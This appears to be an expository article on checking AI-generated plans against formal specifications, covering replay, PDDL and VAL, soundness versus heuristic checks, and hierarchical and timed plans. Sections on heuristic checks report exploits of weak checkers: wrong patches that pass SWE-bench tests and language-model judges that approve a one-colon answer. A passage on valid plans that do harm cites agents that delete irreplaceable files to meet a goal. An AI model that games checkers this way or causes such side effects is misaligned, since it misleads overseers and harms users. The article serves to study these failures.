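# Verifying AI-generated plans against a specification: sound verifiers, heuristic checks and the limits of high accuracy

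## Plans, specifications and what makes a plan valid

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its uses include logistics, manufacturing and the control of rovers and spacecraft. For decades the programs that find such sequences, called planners, were purpose-built search algorithms. Large language models now write plans too, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) found the strongest of them competitive with the best specialised planners. A plan from a language model is not guaranteed to work, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate checking program and discarded the failures. Such a program, called a verifier, takes a plan and a description of the task, and accepts the plan, rejects it or gives no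 verdict.

### A delivery problem

A truck and a red package are in Paris, and a blue package is in Lille. The red package has to go to Lille and the blue package to Lyon. Two-way roads connect Paris to Lille and Lyon, but no road connects Lille and Lyon directly.

A planner receives this situation as a list of facts. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The *initial state* here contains at(truck, Paris), at(red, Paris), at(blue, Lille) and one fact for each direction of each road. The *goal* is two facts, at(red, Lille) and at(blue, Lyon), so the truck may end up anywhere.

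Actions change the state. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes false or true:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| load(p, c) | at(p, c), at(truck, c) | at(p, c) | in(p, truck) |
| unload(p, c) | in(p, truck), at(truck, c) | in(p, truck) | at(p, c) |
| drive(x, y) | at(truck, x), road(x, y) | at(truck, x) | at(truck, y) |

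Two conventions keep the description short. Any fact not listed in the initial state is false, and any fact that an action does not mention stays as it was. When the truck drives to Lille with the red package aboard, in(red, truck) remains true.

The table of actions is the *domain model*. The domain model, the initial state, the goal and any further constraints make up the *specification*. A plan's validity is relative to a specification, so the same list of actions can be valid against one specification and invalid against another.

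### The definition, and a check by hand

Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, del(a) for the facts it makes false and add(a) for the facts it makes true. Let I be the initial state and G the goal. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid if there are states s₀, …, sₙ such that:

- s₀ = I
- pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n
- sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ) for every i from 1 to n
- G ⊆ sₙ

In words, a plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state produced by the earlier actions, and the final state satisfies the goal. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) gives essentially this definition in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its preconditions may also contain "or" and "not", so the state must entail the precondition, whereas in the simple version above it must contain a set of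 facts.

Even the order of the two set operations matters. Suppose the specification included a ring road from Paris back to Paris. Driving the truck along it would both delete and add at(truck, Paris). The definition applies deletions first, so the truck is in Paris afterwards. If additions were applied first, the deletion would then remove at(truck, Paris), leaving the truck with no location.

Here is a plan for the two deliveries, with the position of everything after each step:

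| Step | Action | Preconditions | Truck | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load(red, Paris) | both hold | Paris | in truck | Lille |
| 2 | drive(Paris, Lille) | both hold | Lille | in truck | Lille |
| 3 | unload(red, Lille) | both hold | Lille | Lille | Lille |
| 4 | load(blue, Lille) | both hold | Lille | Lille | in truck |
| 5 | drive(Lille, Paris) | both hold | Paris | Lille | in truck |
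| 6 | drive(Paris, Lyon) | both hold | Lyon | Lille | in truck |
| 7 | unload(blue, Lyon) | both hold | Lyon | Lille | Lyon |

The last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

If the first two steps are swapped, so that the truck drives to Lille before the red package is loaded, the plan fails the check at step 2. Loading the red package in Paris requires at(truck, Paris), but the truck is already in Lille. The plan can't be carried out as written, whatever the remaining five steps achieve. A reader who skims it could miss the error, because it still has the same seven actions, with a load, a drive and an unload for each package.

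A plan can also fail because it ends without reaching the goal. Without step 7, every remaining action is possible, but the blue package is still in the truck in Lyon at the end, and the goal requires at(blue, Lyon).

### Why replay is easier than search

The hand check is a small algorithm:

```
replay(I, G, plan):
    s := I
    for each action a in plan, in order:
        if some fact in pre(a) is not in s:
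            return INVALID, with a and the missing fact
        s := (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
    if some fact in G is not in s:
        return INVALID, with the missing fact
    return VALID
```

For the seven-step plan this takes 16 lookups, two for each action and two for the goal. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) calls the check tractable because a plan is finite and a program can simulate its execution. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) describes a plan as its own certificate, since executing the steps is enough to prove that it works.

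Finding a plan is harder than checking one. The truck can be in three places and each package in four (three cities or the truck), which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 possible states. With ten cities and twenty packages, there are 10 × 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²¹. If a road joined every pair of cities, a plan that carried the packages one at a time would need at most 80 actions, which are trivial to replay. People find deliveries like these easy to plan because they already know how trucks work. A general-purpose planner has only the description, and planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every planning problem.

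The advantage depends on the plan being reasonably short. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs has a brief description, but its shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, point out that in the worst case checking can therefore take as long as planning. Wang and Abdulaziz reply in effect that most plans of practical interest are short. Simple replay also assumes that actions happen one at a time and have predictable outcomes. Durations, continuous change and chance all make the check harder.

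### PDDL and VAL

Verifiers and planners need specifications in a form that a computer can read. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee under Drew McDermott of Yale University produced for a planning competition in 1998. In the original manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, restricted the language to the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do, and left out any advice about how to search for a plan. They also adopted the two conventions above, about missing and unmentioned facts. A PDDL specification has two parts. A domain file holds the types of object and the actions, while a problem file holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain file can serve thousands of problems. In PDDL the drive action looks like this:

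```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?y - city)
  :precondition (and (at truck ?x) (road ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (not (at truck ?x)) (at truck ?y)))
```

VAL, the plan validator that researchers use most, came out of the third International Planning Competition in 2002. Entrants produced over 5,000 plans (Howey and Long, 2003, *Validating plans with continuous effects*), too many to check by hand. The competition had also extended PDDL with time and numbers, and planner developers could easily disagree about what the new constructs meant. Fox and Long, who organised the competition, wrote a formal semantics to settle such questions. Few people read a formal semantics closely, but Howey, Long and Fox (2004) argue in *VAL* that a working validator made this one accessible, because entrants could run a doubtful plan through it and see whether it passed. VAL also reports where a plan goes wrong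 and suggests repairs, a feature its developers built for human planners in a space operations project. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check the plans from language models, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5.

### Goals, safety rules and preferences

The definition of validity so far looks at preconditions along the way and at the goal in the final state. Many requirements concern the whole journey. Say the blue package contains solvent and the red one food, and the two must never travel together. Temporal logic can express this. In linear temporal logic, the commonest variety, a formula is true or false of an entire sequence of states. The operator F means "at some point" and G means "at every point":

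- F (at(red, Lille) ∧ at(blue, Lyon)): at some point the red package is in Lille and the blue package is in Lyon.
- G ¬(in(red, truck) ∧ in(blue, truck)): at no point are both packages in the truck.

The F formula expresses the delivery goal and the G formula a safety rule. The F formula is slightly weaker than the goal, because a plan that delivered both packages and then picked one up again would satisfy it, while a planning goal has to hold in the last state. The seven-step plan satisfies both formulas. If steps 3 and 4 are swapped, so that the driver loads the blue package before unloading the red one, the plan still runs and ends in the same state, but the solvent sits beside the food for one step, which breaks the safety rule. A check of the final state cannot detect this violation, but the replay procedure can if we add a line inside its loop to test the rule in each new state.

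Missing a goal also differs from breaking a "never" rule, because adding actions to the end of a plan can achieve the goal but can't undo the violation. In the 1998 version of PDDL, Ghallab and colleagues included "safety constraints" that a plan could violate midway as long as they were true again by the end, so the plan with steps 3 and 4 swapped would have passed. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added operators with their temporal-logic meaning, including `always`, `sometime` and `at end`. Constraints that use these operators can also go in the domain file, to express legal rules and operating procedures that every plan must follow even though nothing physical enforces them.

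Gerevini and Long also separate *hard* constraints (which they call "strong") from *soft* ones. A plan that breaks a hard constraint is invalid. Soft constraints express preferences, for example that the truck should finish the day in Paris, and breaking one only makes the plan worse. The user gives each preference a weight, and a plan's penalty is the sum of the weights of the preferences it breaks. In one of their examples, three preferences have weights 10, 5 and 1, so a plan that breaks the first and third (penalty 11) is worse than one that breaks the second and third (penalty 6). A verifier treats every preference as satisfied when it checks validity, so if the specification lists "keep solvent away from food" as a preference, the verifier will accept plans that ignore it.

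### Checking a plan, a model or a planner

Unlike replay, which follows only the path a plan lays out, *model checking* explores every path. A model checker takes a formal model of a system and a property in temporal logic, searches all reachable states, and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks it. Given the delivery domain and the rule about the two packages, it would find a violation within three actions: load the red package, drive to Lille, load the blue one. The rule therefore does not follow from the domain model and has to go into the specification separately.

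Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, applied model checking to a planner for Mars Express, a European spacecraft in orbit around Mars. They could check, for example, that a transmission to Earth always follows a scientific observation. They stress that testing can reveal errors, but only a search of all reachable states can show that there are none. However, the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the model, as it did with the packages, and this "state explosion" limits exhaustive search to models of moderate size.

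A more ambitious approach is to verify the planner itself, by proving that every answer it gives is correct. Cesta and colleagues consider this much harder than checking its plans one by one. Abdulaziz and Kurz did it for a planner that turns the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to a general solver. They proved the translation correct in both directions, so any plan read off a solution is valid, and every valid plan within the limit corresponds to a solution. Their program was about ten times slower than Madagascar, an established planner of the same type. It also exposed a bug in Madagascar, which sometimes reported that no plan of a certain length existed when one did.

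No plan checker could have caught that bug, because there was no plan to replay. Checking individual plans can catch bad plans but not missed ones. Evidence that a problem has no solution is far harder to check, and Wang and Abdulaziz note that it can be exponentially long. But replay works the same way whether a plan came from a search algorithm, a person or a language model whose inner workings nobody can verify.

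### Valid plans that do harm

A valid plan meets its specification, but it can still do harm because specifications leave things out. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that is told to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The paper also describes a software agent that is told to free up disk space and deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. Both plans achieve their goals, so a verifier that checks only those goals would be right to accept them.

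Weld and Etzioni proposed writing the missing requirements as "dont-disturb" constraints, which take priority over the goal. If the agent can free disk space only by destroying files without a backup, it should refuse the order. The constraint forbids only new harm, so a protected condition that holds in the initial state must still hold after every action, but the agent need not repair what was already broken. Weld and Etzioni chose this form partly because such constraints can never contradict one another, whereas rules that require a condition to hold regardless of the initial state can. An exact check can then cover the safety requirements that somebody thought of and could state in terms of the model's facts. But the delivery specification has no facts about traffic, brakes or the driver's hours, so no plan for the truck can be invalid on those grounds.

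## How sound verifiers differ from heuristic checks

The replay procedure accepts the seven-step delivery plan because every precondition holds and both packages arrive. A language model might also accept the plan, because it resembles plans that work. Both verdicts are right for this plan, but replay accepts only valid plans, whereas a plan the language model accepts is probably valid but may not be.

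### Sound, complete and exact

Let V be a verifier, S a specification and π a plan.

- V is *sound* if, for every S and π: V accepts π ⇒ π is valid for S.
- V is *complete* if, for every S and π: π is valid for S ⇒ V accepts π.
- V is *exact* if it is sound and complete and always reaches a verdict.

A sound verifier accepts only valid plans but may reject some valid ones, so a plan it rejects could still be valid. A complete verifier accepts every valid plan, so any plan it rejects is invalid, but it may also accept invalid plans.

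An exact verifier must also always stop, because a sound and complete verifier could still run forever on an invalid plan. A user waiting for the answer could not tell whether the verifier was about to accept the plan. Replay is exact because it is sound and complete and stops after one pass through the plan.

A missing verdict is also different from a rejection. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that compare a language model's answer to a maths problem with a reference answer. Given correct answers written in unusual ways, one program returned no verdict on 12.7% and accepted the rest. Another always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8%. These defects need different repairs. If Xin had counted crashes as rejections, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would have seemed to catch them all.

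### Two errors in one number

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is valid** | correct | false rejection |
| **Plan is invalid** | false acceptance | correct |

A sound verifier never accepts a plan that violates the specification, and a complete verifier accepts every plan that satisfies it.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so it doesn't distinguish accepting an invalid plan from rejecting a valid one. Suppose there are 900 valid plans and 100 invalid ones. A lenient checker accepts all 1,000, while a strict checker rejects every invalid plan and 100 of the valid ones. Both are 90% accurate, though only the strict checker catches the invalid plans. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of valid plans. With 100 valid plans and 900 invalid ones, the lenient checker's accuracy drops to 10%, while the strict checker's rises to about 99% if it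 still rejects one valid plan in nine.

Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training language models. On one maths benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Accepting no wrong answers on one benchmark does not show that the rule-based checker is sound.

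### Proof and frequency

Soundness is a claim about all specifications and all plans, so a single counterexample refutes it. Accuracy is the proportion of correct verdicts in a sample, or in the population that the sample represents. A *heuristic check* is a test or judgement that tends to be right about whether a plan is valid but is not guaranteed to be. Even a perfect score on a million plans would not prove the check sound, because there are infinitely many possible plans. Such a score can support a statistical bound on the error rate, but only for plans produced in the same way as the sample.

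A proof of soundness starts from the procedure. For replay, the key claim is that after i actions, the variable s equals the state sᵢ in the definition of a valid plan.

1. The claim is true at the start, because the procedure sets s to I.
2. Suppose it is true before action aᵢ. The procedure continues only if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁, and it updates s by the same formula as the definition. The claim is therefore true after aᵢ as well.
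3. The procedure returns VALID only after the last action, and only if G ⊆ sₙ.

An accepted plan therefore meets all four conditions, so replay is sound. If a plan meets all four conditions, none of the procedure's tests can fail, so replay is also complete. The argument does not depend on trucks, the plan's length or where the plan came from. Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator has a computer-checked proof of the same kind.

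A checker's measured accuracy depends on the plans or answers it is tested on as much as on the checker itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. They also describe language-model judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon, and a sample of ordinary answers would be unlikely to include such a case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever strategy the other party uses and guarantees that limit only the average error over a distribution of tasks.

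A guarantee can be probabilistic. In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim by asking random questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the soundness error as a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, even when an adversary chooses how to defend it. For six families of tasks, the paper proves a limit below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. This limit applies to every false claim, however misleading, because the randomness comes from the verifier's questions. A measured error rate of one in eight million would be weaker evidence, because the checker could still accept every false claim of some rare type.

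*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) puts such differences on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1. At level 6, the test procedure would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8, its users also know how much remains uncovered when they stop it. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability cannot be higher. A formal proof that no failure can occur is the special case in which the bound is zero.

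### Rejecting everything, and stopping early

A verifier that rejects every plan is sound, since it never accepts an invalid one, but it is useless. A claim of soundness is therefore informative only with some account of which valid plans the verifier accepts. Real verifiers can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a proof checker with a time limit could in principle fail on every correct solution, though they don't know whether this happens in practice.

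An exhaustive search that stops after a fixed number of steps is harder to classify. A plan with loops or choices allows many runs, some possibly endless, and a checker may examine only the first k steps of each. For example, the rule might be that the food and the solvent must never travel together, and the plan might let the truck driver take any action whose preconditions hold. The shortest violation takes three steps, so a search of every run up to two steps finds none.

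A verifier that accepted the plan after searching only two steps would be unsound for the rule as stated, but sound for the weaker rule "never in the first two steps". This kind of search is called bounded model checking, and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes its guarantee as a mathematical proof up to a bound.

The verifier can regain soundness by returning no verdict when it reaches the limit without finding a violation. Alternatively, its designers can prove that the limit is high enough. The delivery problem has 48 states, and the shortest route to any reachable state never visits a state twice, so it takes at most 47 actions. If a search to 47 steps never found both packages in the truck, the rule would hold for runs of any length.

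### Unit tests and simulators

Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a robot's plan takes the form of a program, passing the tests shows that it works on those inputs, but it may still fail on others. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell by as much as 19–29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. In another study they cite, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Badly written tests can also reject correct programs. In the same study, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

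If the specification consists of a physics simulator's own equations and one exact starting state, a single deterministic run is enough to determine whether the plan works, as with replay. Specifications for real robots usually cover many possible conditions, such as any floor friction within a given range and any box weight from four to six kilograms. Each run then tests only one of infinitely many combinations.

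A simulator can also miss collisions that happen between time steps. If it updates every ten milliseconds, it might place a fast-moving arm on one side of a thin cable at one update and on the other side at the next, without registering a collision. A sound check would have to cover every value in the ranges and every moment between updates.

Researchers disagree about how to classify unit tests. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) list them alongside VAL as "hard" critics, which judge correctness, and also allow simulators in that role. Stroebl and colleagues call unit tests "imperfect" verifiers, unlike proof checkers, which they say never produce false acceptances. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the specification. Running the tests is an exact check of whether a program passes them, but only a heuristic check of whether it does what its user wanted.

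### Votes, fixed rules and experts

A majority vote among several language models can be more reliable than one model's verdict, but it can still be wrong. Under a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, the majority's reliability only approaches certainty as voters are added, even if each is right more often than not and they err independently. For example, nine independent voters who were each wrong 32% of the time would all be wrong on about one item in 28,000.

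Language models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error rate was about 32%, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimated that the panel was worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes.

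Better models have not removed the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Neither experiment involved plans, but both are evidence against treating agreement between models as a substitute for proof.

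A deterministic check can also be unsound. One program that Xin tested treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Of Xin's 1,287 off-by-one cases, 1,081 had correct values below 10,000, so a tester who used only those would have seen no errors. A plan verifier that applied the same tolerance to a rover's energy budget of 10,000 units would accept a plan that needs 10,001.

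Human experts fail differently. Someone who replays a plan by hand follows a sound procedure but can misread a line, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* stresses that people may misjudge even a check laid out for them. A language model told to follow the procedure can also make mistakes. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), language models used as verifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, gave verdicts that were close to chance.

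### VerifyLLM

The use of temporal logic does not by itself make a check sound. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, describe a system that reviews plans for household robots before execution. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the task description into a formula of linear temporal logic.
2. Spot, a software library for such formulas, checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the model tries again, up to three times.
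3. The system extracts the formula's basic propositions, such as "add tea", and gives them to a language model together with a few neighbouring actions from the plan.
4. The language model decides whether to keep, move or remove each action, or to insert a missing one.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, classifies VerifyLLM under temporal logic, but a language model judges the plans. VerifyLLM outputs a rewritten plan, and no program checks the plan against the temporal logic formula.

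The experiments fit this reading. Grigorev and colleagues scored the rewritten plans from 0 to 1 by their similarity to reference plans. Removing the formulas lowered the score only from 0.183 to 0.178, but removing the language model's review lowered it to 0.072.

The formula in the tea-making example is F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve), which requires each event to happen at some point, in any order. A robot that served the tea first and heated the water last would satisfy it. A short program could check a plan against this formula exactly, and it would catch the missing tea in the example plan but not a wrong order.

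### Other meanings of "verifier"

Machine-learning papers use "verifier" much more loosely. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, it covers answer checkers, test suites and language models that grade responses. Stroebl and colleagues note that some papers also apply it to reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers. Somebody must set a threshold before a score can be used to accept or reject an answer. Raising the threshold can reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections, but it does not make a heuristic check sound.

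The term "soundness" has also come to be used more loosely. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measures soundness by counting false acceptances and reports 23, but under the strict definition a single false acceptance makes a verifier unsound. All 23 occurred because a language model altered the text when passing it to a checking program, so the program checked the wrong text.

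A learned verifier can be sound in principle. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that learn from an expert's corrections, assuming that the correct criterion belongs to a known set of candidates. To limit its total mistakes, a learner can accept or reject by majority vote among the candidates that fit every correction so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes, but some of these may be false acceptances.

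A sound learner must accept a step only when it meets every remaining candidate criterion. The learner then makes no false acceptances, provided the correct criterion is among the candidates. But each false rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so a learner that starts with 1,000 candidates could make 999 false rejections. Balcan and colleagues show that in some cases, allowing one extra false acceptance prevents arbitrarily many false rejections.

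### What the errors cost

A planner can usually try again after a false rejection. Suppose that one in ten proposed plans is valid and that attempts are independent. A sound verifier that rejects half of the valid plans will accept a plan after an average of 20 attempts, and that plan will be valid. A complete verifier that accepts 5% of the invalid plans will accept one after an average of about seven attempts, but 31% of the plans it accepts will be invalid.

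Balcan and colleagues add that a system may build further steps on a mistake it has accepted. Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing such mistakes in programming tasks, where a correct program earned one point and a wrong program that passed the tests lost points. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty for a mistake exceeded the reward for a correct program, the best number for some weak models was zero.

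Retrying does not help if the verifier rejects every valid plan for a certain kind of problem. Retrying also works only when waiting is safe. For example, if an aircraft has lost its engines, a verifier that makes cautious assumptions about wind might reject a landing plan that would have worked. While the planner looks for another, the aircraft loses height and has fewer places to land.

Let q be the probability that the plan is valid, A the harm from carrying out an invalid plan and R the harm from not acting. If a valid plan does no harm, acting is better when (1 − q)A < R. For an ordinary delivery, R is the harm from a late parcel, so if an invalid plan could injure someone, q has to be close to 1. For the aircraft, R is about as large as A, so almost any plan with a chance of working is better than none. A sound verifier can still help in an emergency, but only if it is fast and rejects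 few valid plans.

### The case for heuristic checks

Soundness requires a specification, and some qualities of a plan are hard to define formally. Kambhampati and colleagues give the examples of style, personal preference and whether people would find a robot's behaviour understandable. In their design, language models can critique plans for these qualities, while sound verifiers check correctness.

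Some preferences can be checked exactly rather than heuristically. For example, "the truck should finish the day in Paris" is a soft constraint, but a program can determine whether a plan satisfies it. Nobody has a comparable test for "the route should be considerate to the people who live along it", so in practice that preference can only be judged fallibly or left unchecked.

Heuristic checks can also catch problems that the specification omits. Grigorev and colleagues mention a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass. If the domain model doesn't record which way up the glass is, an exact verifier may accept the plan. A language model trained on descriptions of everyday life might flag it, along with the steamroller that Weld and Etzioni's robot leaves on the highway. These objections are right about the world, but they count as false rejections when judged against the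 specification.

A system can use both kinds of check without losing soundness. If it accepts a plan only when a sound verifier and a language model both accept it, every accepted plan is still valid, but the language model causes extra false rejections when it wrongly rejects valid plans. If the language model can also override the verifier's rejections, the system is no longer sound.

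## Which kinds of planning have an exact verifier

Replay is exact for the delivery problem because so little can happen there. The truck does one thing at a time, every action has a single known outcome, and nothing changes unless the plan changes it. Other kinds of planning relax these assumptions, and some of them still allow an exact check. Four conditions decide whether one is possible:

- The plan has a precise form, so nobody can dispute which actions it contains or when they happen.
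- The specification fully models the effects of the actions, and anything else that can change while the plan runs.
- Success has a formal definition.
- An algorithm can decide whether any given plan meets that definition, at an acceptable cost.

The conditions on form, effects and success make validity a mathematical question, and the last condition concerns whether a computer can answer it. Computer scientists usually consider a check practical if it takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Several of the checks below are NP-complete. Every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find that evidence. For co-NP-complete problems, the same is true of "no" answers. A polynomial-time method for any of these problems would prove that P equals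 NP, which is still an open question.

### Single steps, in a fixed or open order

In classical planning, the setting of the delivery problem, the initial facts are known and actions have predictable, instantaneous effects. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, note that a program can compute the state after a sequence of actions in polynomial time by applying the definition one action at a time.

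Verification time is polynomial in the length of the plan, but the plan can be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. If such problems always had short plans, they would belong to NP, which most researchers believe is an easier class. A solvable problem always has a short plan if its actions only make facts true. Each action in the shortest plan must then add a new fact, so the plan has no more actions than there are facts.

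A plan can also leave the order of some actions open, in which case it is valid only if every permitted order works. Ten actions with no fixed order have 3,628,800 possible orders. In an example by Nebel and Bäckström, a robot in a hall has two errands. One is to go to room A, make a phone call and return to the hall, and the other is to go to room B, recharge and return. If a plan fixes the order within each errand but not between them, there are 20 ways to interleave the six actions. The robot can carry out only two of them, because it has to finish one errand before starting the other.

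A checker does not have to try all 20. For each action e and each of its preconditions p, it can test whether:

1. p is true initially, or some action that must come before e makes it true;
2. no action that could come either before or after e makes p false;
3. whenever an action that must come before e makes p false, another action between the two makes it true again.

The robot must be in the hall to leave it for room B. The plan fails on point 2 because it also lets the robot leave for room A first, and then the robot is no longer in the hall. A verifier can treat the goal as the preconditions of an imaginary last action.

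Nebel and Bäckström proved by induction that if every precondition passes the test, every action can be carried out in every permitted order. This needed proof because the test relies on the effects of other actions without knowing whether the robot can carry them out. The test is therefore exact and takes polynomial time, provided that each action always has the same preconditions and effects. If effects depend on the state, as with the robot's charger, which refills an empty battery but damages a full one, the problem becomes co-NP-complete. One bad order is enough to show that such a plan is invalid, but there may be no quick way to show that no bad order exists.

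### Hierarchical plans

In hierarchical planning, the specification also contains *methods*, recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones until only actions remain. The usual form is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. A plan is valid if the methods can produce it from the original task and every action can be carried out. If the driver adds a round trip to Lyon before loading anything, replay would still accept the plan because both packages arrive. But the plan is invalid as an HTN plan if no method includes such a detour.

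Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking HTN plans is NP-complete, even for very simple problems and even when the action sequence is known to be executable. The hard part is working out which method produced which action. When two deliveries interleave, a drive to Lille could belong to either, and the number of possible assignments multiplies with every delivery. If the planner outputs its breakdown of the task along with the actions, the checker only has to confirm that each step of the breakdown follows a method and replay the result.

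The check is also easier if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence and different tasks never interleave. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* treats actions as words, tasks as phrases and methods as the rules of a context-free grammar, so CYK, a standard parsing algorithm, can check the plan in polynomial time. CYK starts with single actions and works up to longer stretches of the plan, recording which tasks could have produced each stretch. The plan follows the methods if the original task is among those recorded for the whole plan. The paper extends CYK to methods that have their own preconditions.

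### Plans with durations

When actions take time and overlap, a plan has to give each action a start time and a duration. Wang and Abdulaziz use the example of someone who must mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. A match burns for five seconds, mending a fuse takes two, and the person has only one free hand. This is a valid plan for two fuses:

| Action | Start | Duration | End |
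|---|---|---|---|
| light the match | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| mend fuse 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| mend fuse 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 4.2 |

The match has to burn throughout each repair. The interval from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds contains infinitely many instants, but the checker has to examine only six in the whole plan, because facts change only when an action starts or ends. These moments are called *happenings*. A plan with n actions has at most 2n of them, so a program can sort them and replay the plan from one to the next. It also checks that each duration is within its limits and that conditions such as "the match is burning" hold at every happening while the action runs. A third repair from 4.3 to 6.3 seconds would fail the check, because the match goes out at 5. Abdulaziz has also worked with Lukas Koller on a validator for timed plans with a computer-checked proof of correctness.

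Simultaneous actions need an extra rule. The second repair needs a free hand, and the first one frees the hand only when it ends. If the second repair started at the instant the first ended, the result would depend on which event came first. The definition therefore forbids actions from happening together if they affect each other's conditions or effects, and it can also require a minimum gap between them. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, interpret this gap as the shortest time in which the plan's executor can respond. The size of the gap is part of the specification, so the plan above is valid if the specification sets the minimum at 0.1 seconds but invalid if it sets it at 0.5 seconds.

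Checking a timed plan can be easy even where finding one is impossible in general. Wang and Abdulaziz cite a proof that timed planning is undecidable if an action may overlap with another copy of itself and the time gaps may be arbitrarily small. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. But a given plan has a finite number of actions with definite times, so replaying it is still simple.

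### Continuous change and outside events

Battery charge, fuel levels and temperatures change between happenings as well as at them. If a battery drains at a constant rate from one happening to the next, its charge is lowest at one end of the interval, so a verifier still only has to check the happenings. According to Fox and Long's paper on PDDL2.1, this shortcut requires that every change and every constraint be linear, and that no changing quantity affect the rate at which another changes.

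Plans are harder to verify when a quantity follows a curve over time. Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, describe a solar-powered lander modelled on Beagle 2, a lost Mars probe, whose battery must never fall below a safety threshold. In one of their plans, the battery begins at 45% and falls to about 20%, reaching its lowest point 2.95 hours after dawn, when the rising output of the solar panels catches up with the demand from the instruments. No action starts or ends then, so a checker that looked only at the start and end of each action would miss the low point.

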